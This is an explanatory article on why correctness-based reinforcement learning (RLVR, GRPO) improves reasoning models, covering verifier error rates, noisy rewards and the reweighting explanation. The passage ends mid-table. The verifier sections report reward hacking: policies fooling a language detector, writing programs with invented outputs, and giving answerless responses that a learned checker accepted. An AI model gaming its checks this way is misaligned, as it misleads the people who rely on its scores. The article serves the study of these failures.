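# Why correctness-based rewards improve reasoning models: the competing explanations

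## What a correctness reward is and what needs explaining

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models by using a fixed rule, usually a short computer program, to mark each response right or wrong. An optimisation algorithm then makes responses like the right ones more probable. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the model's final answer with a reference answer. For a programming problem, it runs the model's code against a set of tests. The correctness reward is 1 if the response passes and 0 if it fails. RLVR does not grade the working or use a second neural network to estimate how good the response is.

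Developers use the method mainly on reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes it as the basis of most open reasoning models. The gains can be very large, and researchers disagree about why, because a right-or-wrong mark contains so little information about how to reason.

### One training step

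Training starts from a base model, which here means the model just before reinforcement learning. Some base models have had only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. Others have also been tuned on worked examples or human preferences. The model writes a response one token at a time, drawing each token at random from a probability distribution, so two attempts at the same problem usually differ. RLVR depends on these differences because it works by comparing attempts.

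A typical response consists of a chain of thought, which is the written-out working, followed by a final answer. The model being trained is called the policy, the general term in reinforcement learning for whatever picks the actions. Here the policy is a probability distribution over all the responses the model might give to a prompt. The verifier is the program that marks the responses. The verifier has to find the final answer before checking it, so DeepSeek had its models put their final answers to mathematics problems in a set format, such as inside a box (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training set because their correctness is hard to determine.

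The rest of the step depends on the algorithm. The de facto standard, according to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek published in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each problem the policy writes a group of responses, and the verifier marks each one. The algorithm then gives every response an advantage, a number for how much better it scored than the average of its group:

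$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, $G$ is the number of responses in the group, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the policy writes eight responses and two are right. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each right response gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The eight advantages add up to zero. (Software that divides by seven instead of eight when it computes the standard deviation gets 0.463, and so +1.62 and −0.54. Nothing else changes.)

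The same arithmetic for other groups of eight shows how the push depends on how often the policy succeeds:

| Right responses out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

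A lone success on a hard problem gets a strong push upwards, and a lone failure on an easy problem gets an equally strong push downwards. If all eight responses are right or all eight are wrong, as at the two ends of the table, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is then also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) DAPO, a variant of GRPO that *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses, discards such groups.

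So the policy learns only from problems that it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. If it solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a group of 16 responses has only about a 15% chance of containing a success, so the policy learns nothing from most groups for that problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore describes the main difficulty of RLVR as exploration, or finding rare successes in a vast space of possible responses.

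The last part of the step is the update. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, write it in simplified form as

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid q)$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid q)$ is the probability that the policy, with weights $\theta$, gives response $y_i$ to problem $q$. Each term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid q)$ is the direction in which to change the weights so as to make that response more probable. The advantage decides whether to go in that direction or the opposite one, and how far. The policy then writes a fresh group of responses to another problem, and the cycle repeats.

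The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, and basic GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. A correct response may contain a mistake that the model later fixes, and in the example above, the tokens of that mistake get an advantage of +1.73 like all the others. If the only error in a wrong response is in its last line, the tokens in its correct steps still get −0.58.

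### Clipping, the KL penalty and pass@k

Generating responses is expensive, so developers often take several optimisation steps on one batch of them. After the first of these steps the policy is no longer quite the policy that wrote the responses, and if it moves too far the old marks become a poor guide. Clipping limits the movement. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced it as part of PPO, the algorithm from which GRPO descends. Let $\rho$ be a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the response. The algorithm then maximises

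$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where the clip function holds $\rho$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token that had probability 0.10 in a right response yields no further gain once its probability passes 0.12. A token in a wrong response yields no further gain once its probability has fallen by a fifth. The limit is relative, so it binds hardest on unlikely tokens. One that starts at 0.90 can never reach its ceiling of 1.08.

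Schulman and colleagues tested the idea on seven simulated robotics tasks. They scaled the scores so that an untrained random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Training with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82, while training with no limit averaged −0.39, worse than the untrained policy. The right setting for language models varies a good deal. In one stage of training its R1 model, DeepSeek used $\varepsilon = 10$, which permits an elevenfold rise in probability.

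The KL penalty (for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) is a second restraint. The algorithm subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a fixed reference model, usually an earlier copy of itself. In *DeepSeekMath* the measure for each token is

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

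which is zero when the two models give the token the same probability and positive otherwise. A coefficient $\beta$ sets how much it counts. If the policy has doubled a token's probability, the measure comes to about 0.19. At the $\beta$ of 0.04 in DeepSeekMath the cost is about 0.008, and at the 0.001 that DeepSeek later used for R1 it is about 0.0002, next to advantages of around 1. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps in that later work, so the restraint on total movement was slight. Some recent recipes, such as the one in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), have no KL penalty at all.

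Much of the argument over why RLVR works turns on a measurement, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled responses to a problem is right. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the usual way to estimate it. They sample $n$ responses, count the $c$ that are right, and compute

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

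The fraction is the share of possible sets of $k$ responses that contain no right one. For the group of eight with two right, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is $1 - 15/70 \approx 0.79$. Codex, the programming model that Chen and colleagues tested, solved 28.8% of 164 problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred, so it could solve many problems that it usually failed.

### Where the method came from

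Correctness rewards replaced learned reward models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a neural network (the reward model) to predict which response people will prefer. They then train the policy using that network's scores. The usual algorithm was PPO, which needs another network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the final reward from a partial response. DeepSeek's researchers designed GRPO to avoid this extra network by comparing each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. Their first GRPO runs still used a trained reward model, so GRPO and correctness rewards were not introduced together.

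The name RLVR dates from November 2024, when the Allen Institute for AI published *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for training open models. *Tulu 3* kept the objective of RLHF but replaced the reward model with a verification function. It used PPO, with a reward of 10 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, on about 30,000 prompts made up of math problems and instructions with checkable constraints. The paper cites precursors, including methods for bootstrapping a model's reasoning and reinforcement learning on the results of running code.

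The gains were modest. The model with 8 billion parameters rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH, a harder set from competitions. The 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5% on GSM8K. Both models had already been extensively tuned by other methods, which left less for the last stage to add. In the same experiments, a weaker KL penalty let the policy drift further from its starting point, and its average score across a range of tests usually fell as it drifted. On this evidence, correctness rewards looked like only a useful finishing step.

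### The DeepSeek-R1-Zero result

Two months later DeepSeek reported a much larger effect. Its researchers applied GRPO to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, without first training it on worked examples. Half of the reward was for correctness and half was for format, which required only that the model enclose its reasoning between designated tags. They named the resulting model DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

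Their main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students in which every answer is a whole number. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's pass@1 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Accuracy reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common answer from several attempts at each problem. The examination had thirty problems across its two papers, so the rise in pass@1 means the model solved about nineteen more problems on an average attempt. Its final score was well above the human competitors' average.

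Responses also grew much longer during training, and the model went back over its own work more often, though the reward was for neither. At step 8,200 of 10,400, the researchers doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both accuracy and length jumped. Part of the rise therefore came with the higher limit, which complicates the comparison a little. But the higher limit would have been of little use to the base model unless training had also taught it to use the extra tokens productively.

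This result is a good test case because the model was trained with so little feedback. It had no worked examples after pretraining, so the verifier's marks were its only new information about which answers were right. Each step used 32 problems with 16 responses each, or 512 responses, so the whole run produced about 5.3 million marks. A right-or-wrong mark carries at most one bit of information, so all the correctness feedback in the run would fit in less than 0.7 megabytes.

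That ceiling alone does not settle how much a model can learn from the reward, since a few million well-chosen bits can specify a lot. But each mark covers a response that may run to tens of thousands of tokens, and it does not show which steps were good, wasted or wrong, yet accuracy rose by 62 percentage points. In later experiments, some models improved even when the marks were random.

### Five explanations

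Researchers have proposed five main explanations, and each leads to a prediction that the others do not make:

- The reward is accurate and hard to exploit, so training can run for thousands of steps without the policy drifting towards responses that merely score well (DeepSeek avoided reward models for this reason). If so, gains should shrink as the verifier makes more errors, and should collapse when the policy can trigger the errors at will.
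- Training reweights answers that the base model already gives, making the right ones more probable relative to the wrong ones. If that is all it does, the base model should solve every problem the trained model solves, provided it gets enough attempts.
- Training selects useful behaviours that the base model picked up in pretraining but shows only now and then, such as checking its work, and makes them its default. The same reward should then do a great deal for a model that has these behaviours and little for one that lacks them.
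- Rewarding right answers indirectly rewards correct steps, because sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does. This is the view of Wen and colleagues. It predicts that a growing share of the model's right answers will rest on valid working, a change that pass@k cannot register because it counts only final answers.
- Training builds new skills by combining old ones. The trained model should then succeed on combinations deeper than any it met in training, including some that the base model fails however many attempts it gets.

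Most of these explanations are compatible. The accuracy of the reward concerns the feedback itself, while the other four explanations concern what the feedback changes in the model, so an accurate reward could be at work alongside any of them. Reweighting is also compatible with the rewarding of correct steps, because if responses with sound reasoning are right more often, reweighting makes them more probable. Selection is close to reweighting on a larger scale. When a model checks its work more often, every response that includes checking becomes more probable, even on problems outside the training set. Reweighting individual answers gives no reason to expect that effect on new problems.

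The real conflict is between the new-skills explanation and the strong form of reweighting, according to which training adds nothing that the base model could not already reach. The two can be true of different problems, but not of the same model on the same problem. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) places the cases on a single scale, from behaviours that are already likely, through rare but reachable ones, to discoveries that need search, interaction or new information in addition to the reward. "Reachable" is a matter of degree, because a language model ordinarily gives every possible response some probability above zero, however small. In practice, then, the dispute is about how many attempts the base model should get.

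Accuracy and selection can both contribute to the gain, but the more of it selection explains, the less is left for accuracy to explain. If a base model already has good reasoning habits and needs only a little training to use them, a fairly inaccurate reward might be enough, and the verifier's accuracy would explain much less of the gain than it first appears to.

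## An accurate reward that is hard to exploit

A reward model learns from a limited number of human judgements, so it always scores some responses too highly. A policy trained against it generates a vast number of responses and shifts towards those that score best. Eventually it produces some that the reward model overrates, and training then makes such responses more frequent, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

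In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured what happens when a policy is optimised too far against a reward model. They used one large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its scores, and optimised policies against the smaller ones. As optimisation continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose at first and then fell. Developers who use reward models therefore stop training early, keep the policy close to its starting point with a KL penalty, or retrain the reward model as the policy changes.

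DeepSeek's researchers said they used rule-based rewards to train R1-Zero because they had found that neural reward models can suffer from reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining a reward model would have taken more computing power and complicated the process. A program that checks whether two numbers match gives the same result however confident the model's reasoning sounds. If the program is also nearly always right, its score will remain a reliable measure of correctness over thousands of training steps.

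### How often the checkers are wrong

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used rule-based checkers for mathematics on several models' answers to problems from four training datasets. They used GPT-4o to label the answers right or wrong, and its labels agreed closely with those of human annotators on a sample of 1,000. For all three checkers, more than 99% of the answers they accepted were right (precision). But they accepted an average of only 86% of the right answers (recall), and only 78% on the hardest dataset.

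Most of the rejected right answers were in an unexpected form. A checker may fail to match 0.5π with 90°, or 3 hours with 180 minutes. Recall was lower for stronger models, which solve harder problems with more complicated answers. On general science questions it fell below 60%. The checker's settings also matter. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of popular mathematics checkers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference.

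A checker's precision differs from its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, because precision also depends on how many of the answers were right to begin with. If half of the answers are right, a checker with 99% precision and 86% recall accepts about 0.9% of wrong answers and rejects 14% of right ones.

Test suites for code tend to err in the opposite direction, by accepting wrong programs, because a program can pass every test and still fail on an input nobody thought to test. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, cites Rajan's audit of two public benchmarks, in which the tests for between 25% and 28.5% of tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. So the claim that rules err mainly by rejecting right answers holds for mathematics, but a general defence of correctness rewards also needs to show that accepting wrong answers does little harm.

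### How errors weaken the signal

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what a given rate of errors does to GRPO. Their analysis starts with a single number for the quality of a verifier:

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

TPR is the true-positive rate, the chance that the verifier accepts a right response. FPR is the false-positive rate, the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Statisticians know $J$ as Youden's index and use it to rate diagnostic tests. $J$ is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong responses equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong responses more often than right ones.

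Gupta and Joshi report figures from Cai and colleagues for two verifiers on one set of mathematics problems. A rule checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, which gives a $J$ of 0.90. A language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, which gives a $J$ of 0.50.

The derivation takes a few lines. Let $p$ be the chance that the policy gets a problem wrong. Assume that the verifier's errors are random, so that every right response has the same chance of acceptance and every wrong response has the same chance too. The average reward is then

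$$q = (1-p)\,\text{TPR} + p\,\text{FPR} = \text{TPR} - Jp$$

Each reward is 0 or 1, so its standard deviation is $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$. For a large group, the expected advantage of a right response under GRPO is

$$\frac{\text{TPR} - q}{\sigma} = \frac{Jp}{\sigma}$$

and that of a wrong response is

$$\frac{\text{FPR} - q}{\sigma} = -\frac{J(1-p)}{\sigma}$$

Subtracting one from the other gives the gap between them:

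$$\frac{Jp}{\sigma} + \frac{J(1-p)}{\sigma} = \frac{J}{\sigma}$$

This gap is what pushes the policy towards right responses. (Some variants of GRPO skip the division by $\sigma$, and for them the gap is simply $J$.)

To turn the gap into a speed of learning, Rad and colleagues describe the policy's leaning towards a wrong response by a number $z$, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. An average update changes $z$ in proportion to $-p(1-p)$ times the gap. A small change in $z$ then changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much. With a learning rate $\eta$, the result is

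$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Apart from the minus sign and $J$, every factor on the right is positive whenever the policy is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so the sign of $J$ determines whether wrong answers become rarer or more common. When $J$ is positive, they become rarer until the policy is always right. When $J$ is zero, training doesn't push the policy either way on average. A coin-flip reward is one such case, although some models improve when trained on it in practice. When $J$ is negative, training makes the policy steadily worse. Rad and colleagues describe the positive case as "rate, not fate", meaning that errors in the reward slow learning but don't change the final result.

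A verifier that accepts 10% of wrong responses and rejects 30% of right ones has a TPR of 0.7 and an FPR of 0.1, so $J$ is 0.6. If the policy gets a quarter of its responses right, the average reward is $0.25 \times 0.7 + 0.75 \times 0.1 = 0.25$, and the standard deviation is 0.433. A right response has an expected advantage of $0.6 \times 0.75/0.433 \approx +1.04$, and a wrong one has $-0.6 \times 0.25/0.433 \approx -0.35$. Both are 60% of what they would be with a perfect verifier, +1.73 and −0.58.

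The loss varies with the policy's accuracy, because the errors also change $\sigma$:

| Responses that are right | Gap with a perfect verifier | Gap with $J = 0.6$ | Share of the push that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.33 | 1.64 | 49% |
| 25% | 2.31 | 1.39 | 60% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.22 | 61% |
| 90% | 3.33 | 1.25 | 38% |

Rad and colleagues estimate that a verifier with a $J$ of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed. According to the table, this estimate works best for problems of medium difficulty. False negatives do more harm on problems that the policy has nearly mastered, because most of the zeros in a group then go to correct answers that the verifier rejected.

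A KL penalty changes this conclusion. With the penalty, the policy settles where the push from the reward balances the pull back towards the reference model. A smaller $J$ weakens the push, so the policy settles closer to the reference model and its final accuracy is lower. This matters less for R1-Zero and many recent recipes, which use small penalties, than it would have for older recipes.

### Tests with randomly flipped rewards

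Rad and colleagues tested the theory on Python programming. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 10,239 problems, using groups of eight and no KL penalty. They randomly flipped some of the unit test results. Each run lasted 1,410 steps, and they repeated each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

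| $J$ | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The direction of change matches the prediction in every row. The "fate" half of the claim remains open because the runs stopped before any of them had levelled off at a final accuracy. In the last row, the policy lost nearly all its ability, although a $J$ of −0.1 should have made it worse only slowly. Rad and colleagues partly explain this by suggesting that a deteriorating policy may write responses that overrun the length limit. The software scores those responses as 0, which adds false negatives and lowers $J$ further.

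Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that training tolerated more noise. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with three tests each, and gave partial credit for each test passed. Their main form of noise switched every pass to a fail and every fail to a pass within a whole group. With up to 20% of groups inverted, the average score late in training was within 1 point of the 0.890 that the model reached on clean rewards. At 30%, it was 2 points lower. The best score in each run was on average 8 points lower at 40% and 30 points lower at 50%. The error bars allow larger losses at the low rates (at 20%, they range from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8).

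Inverting every reward in a group is a mild kind of noise because it reverses the sign of every advantage but leaves its size unchanged. If this happens to a fraction $f$ of groups, the average advantage is $1 - 2f$ times the clean one, so it keeps the correct sign for any $f$ below one half. Flipping the results of individual responses does more harm. At a rate of 10%, it lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864 for Qwen3 8B and from 0.905 to 0.866 for GLM4 9B, though most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs.

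At a 10% rate, both kinds of noise have a $J$ of 0.8, but they affect $\sigma$ differently. Suppose rewards are right-or-wrong and the policy solves a problem one time in eight. Inverting 10% of groups leaves 80% of the average push, while flipping 10% of individual verdicts leaves only 66%, because false positives among the many wrong responses raise the standard deviation. In a group with one right response, a single false positive cuts that response's advantage from +2.65 to +1.73 and gives a wrong response the same +1.73. So even when errors are purely random, $J$ determines the direction of learning but only partly determines its speed.

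In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards for some mathematics questions, so that every wrong answer to those questions earned 1 and every right answer earned 0. Gupta and Joshi report that with 40% of the questions flipped, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of the MATH competition set. With no flips, it reached 75.85%. Although the verifier's $J$ was only 0.2 with the flips, the model improved by about 95% as much as it did without them.

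That figure probably overstates how well the noisy reward works. Huang and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-7B at 64.6% on the same 500 problems before any reinforcement learning, so a starting score of 4.82% suggests that the model was mostly failing to format its answers as required. Much of the rise may have come from learning the format, which is easy to learn from a weak signal.

The theory cannot explain one result from the same experiments. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped 30% of the rewards. That gives a $J$ of 0.4, twice the value at which Qwen2.5-7B did well, and the formula predicts only slower learning. The formula distinguishes models only by how often they are right, which can change the speed of learning but never its direction. One possible cause is chance, because the formula describes an average update, while a real update is based on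 a handful of responses and has a random part that does not shrink when $J$ does. When $J$ is small, the reward signal may be too weak to stop these random changes from making some models worse, though nobody has shown that this happened to Llama.

Random flips also do more damage in other training set-ups. Gupta and Joshi report that the flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points for El Mansouri and colleagues, who used a KL penalty and no clipping. Restoring the clipping in a short run recovered about 6 points, so the set-up caused some of the loss.

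### Whether false positives cost more than false negatives

At a $J$ of 0.3, Rad and colleagues got 16.0% accuracy when all the reward errors were false negatives and 14.6% when all were false positives. They conclude that false positives are more dangerous, but the rate law they cite in support implies the opposite. Under that law, the remaining errors eventually shrink in proportion to $1/t^2$ if there are no false negatives, which is faster than the $1/t$ rate if there are some.

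The formula for the gap does better, because it covers both early and late training. At 12.8% accuracy, the gap is $0.3/0.19 \approx 1.56$ for a verifier whose only fault is rejecting 70% of right answers, but $0.3/0.44 \approx 0.68$ for one whose only fault is accepting 70% of wrong answers, because the second verifier's rewards vary more. (The formula is not exact for groups as small as eight, where an exact calculation gives 0.75 and 0.60, a smaller difference in the same direction.) The two gaps are equal when the policy is right half the time, and above that point false positives do less harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues' model never got beyond 21%, so their result may reflect the difficulty of the problems more than any general rule.

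Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately, but their experiment cannot settle the matter. They applied each kind of error to a whole group at once. When only one kind occurs in a group, every response gets the same reward, so all the advantages are zero. Swapping the two rates leaves the distribution of advantages unchanged, unless some responses are also penalized for a missing code block.

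False negatives do measurably reduce the gains from ordinary training. Huang and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B with a rule checker and raised its average on six mathematics tests from 41.0% to 55.0%. When they had a small language model recheck every answer the rule rejected, the average reached 57.3%, and further training with the rule alone did not close the gap. On science questions, where the rule accepted only 47% of right answers, rechecking added 3.6 points. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) likewise found that a strong model-based verifier matters most when answers are hard to check. So when errors are random, neither false positives nor false negatives are always worse. The difference between them is larger when the errors follow a pattern.

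### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

The derivation of $J/\sigma$ assumes that the verifier is equally likely to accept any wrong response. Real verifiers make systematic errors, which depend on some feature of the response, and a policy can learn to produce or avoid that feature.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built such errors into a checker for sums of long decimal numbers. Because the task was arithmetic, they knew every true answer and could track how the checker's error rates changed during training. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps of 256 responses each. With an accurate checker, both models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

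Moderate random errors slowed learning but had little effect on final performance. Systematic false negatives also mostly just delayed learning, even in an extreme test in which the checker rejected every answer written in English. Nearly all right answers scored 0 at first. Qwen then learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo learned to fool the language detector, and both went on to improve at arithmetic. A model can earn more reward by avoiding false negatives while still giving right answers.

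Systematic false positives were much more harmful. When the checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps. Almost every response then earned a reward, so the advantages vanished and accuracy plateaued well below the clean result. Egashira and colleagues also made the checker accept any response containing a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy was 85.6% with a clean reward, 64.3% with a word that tends to open an ordinary worked solution, and 0.6% with a word associated with writing computer code.

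The code-related word did so much damage because the model learned not only to use the word but also to write its solutions as programs. It couldn't run them, so it made up the output. Suppose that a tenth of a policy's responses are programs like these and are right 5% of the time, while the rest are in ordinary prose and are right 20% of the time. The faulty checker gives the programs an average reward of 1 and the prose an average of 0.2. Training therefore moves the policy towards code, and its real accuracy falls from 18.5% towards 5%.

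In this example the checker accepts all correct answers and about 12% of wrong ones, so $J$ starts at 0.88, higher than for a mathematics checker with 86% recall. As the policy changes, the false-positive rate climbs towards 100% and $J$ falls towards zero, but it never becomes negative because the checker never rejects a correct answer. The theory of random errors therefore predicts slow learning, or at worst none, but in this example the policy collapses.

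Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depends largely on how often the policy shows the triggering behaviour before training and on its conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that responses with the trigger would have under a perfect checker. A common trigger leads to collapse if it accompanies bad answers and to a plateau if it accompanies good ones. A rare trigger that accompanies bad answers usually dies out before it can do harm.

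A further experiment shows that a checker's error rate can be a poor guide to training results. The experiment halved the range of the checker that accepted near misses on either side of the right answer, so that it accepted them on one side only. This checker made fewer errors at the start but led to worse results, apparently because it taught the model to guess consistently too high or too low.

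Using the true checker on one step in ten was enough to prevent most of the plateaus. Preventing collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the policy kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

Verifiers that developers use in practice fail in similar ways. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to recognise correct answers that their rule had missed. On a fixed set of such cases, its recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%, but it was worse for training than the original model. After about 450 steps, the training reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy's answers fell steeply. The policy had learned to produce responses with no answer in them, which the verifier accepted. Training against the original model went well, even though that model was less accurate. A verifier's accuracy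 on a fixed set of answers therefore does not guarantee that it will remain reliable when a policy is trained against it.

This is the strongest evidence for the view that rules work because they are hard to exploit, but other verifiers can be hard to exploit too. Huang and colleagues also tried a neural network that gave its verdict without first writing out any reasoning. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training, and the policy did at least as well as with any of their other verifiers. Rules can also be exploited, as Ray (2026) found in *Before the Model Learns the Bug* after planting realistic bugs in simple rule-based checkers. A basic search process quickly reached high rewards with wrong answers. Ray's experiments are small and involve no language-model training, but they show that a rule's mistakes can form a pattern too.

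### Leaky test suites

Many test suites for code produce persistent false positives. A wrong program that passes a weak set of tests will pass it every time, so the error does not average out as random noise does. Based on Egashira and colleagues' results, one might expect training with such tests to plateau or worse.

Zhang tested this in a preregistered experiment, recording the main hypotheses and methods of analysis before there was any data. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP tasks, varying only the tests. Five runs used the original tests, about three per task, and five used tests from a separate project, about 105 per task. Each run lasted 400 steps.

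The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. On new tasks, scored with the larger test sets, the models trained on weak tests scored only 0.20 points lower, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.42 points higher to 0.74 points lower. Zhang had decided in advance to count the models as no worse if they were less than 1.5 points behind.

The training rewarded a good deal of faulty code, and overly strict extra tests don't fully explain the false positives. Zhang checked all 2,821 false positives that earned a reward and found that about 48% were actually wrong. The figures for two other small models were 45% and 63%.

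Wrong programs that passed the tests did little harm because the policy never learned to produce more of them. Their share was at its long-run level within the first few steps and did not grow. Untrained base models already wrote the same wrong programs, which looked like genuine attempts to solve the task and shared no common trick. This is probably the main difference from the arithmetic experiments, where a policy could learn to use a word that earned a reward on every problem. A wrong program that passes the tests for one task is no use on the next. However, Zhang's models were small and the runs short, and a stronger policy trained for longer might find an exploit that works across many tasks.

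### What accuracy can explain

An accurate reward explains why DeepSeek could train R1-Zero for so long better than it explains why the model improved. Training ran for 10,400 steps without the answers degenerating into ones that merely scored well, and a reward with an exploitable flaw would probably have ruined the run long before the end. Good evidence for this comes from both planted and real errors.

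It is harder to attribute the gain itself to accuracy. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, a rule that missed many right answers still produced a gain of 14 points, and a better verifier added 2.3. Qwen2.5-7B lost less than 4 points when 40% of the questions had their rewards reversed. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when a smaller share was reversed, so the outcome depended heavily on the model. The formula includes only one fact about the model: how often it is already right. Even a perfect verifier can only mark solutions that the policy has written, and its accuracy does not explain how the policy became able to write them.

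## Reweighting of answers the model already gives

A model that solves a problem once in twenty attempts can already write a correct solution. According to the reweighting explanation, RLVR mainly makes such solutions more likely by shifting probability to them from the model's wrong answers. The reward then only has to separate right answers from wrong ones, which would explain how so little feedback could improve the model so much.

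### The ideal result of training

The argument starts from the objective of RLVR with a KL penalty. For a single problem, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The first sum is the average reward, and the second is the KL divergence from the reference model. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, give the solution, which is a standard result:

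$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

To see why, rearrange it as $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$ and substitute this into the objective, which becomes

$$\beta\log Z\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, which is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. So the objective is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

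With a correctness reward, the formula multiplies the probability of every right response by $e^{1/\beta}$, multiplies that of every wrong response by 1, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a model solves a problem 5% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.2. The multiplier is $e^5 \approx 148.4$, and the new success rate is

$$\frac{0.05\times148.4}{0.05\times148.4+0.95}\approx 0.89$$

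If the model has only four responses to the problem, two right and two wrong, their probabilities might change like this:

| Response | Before | Multiplier | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 4% | 148.4 | 70.9% |
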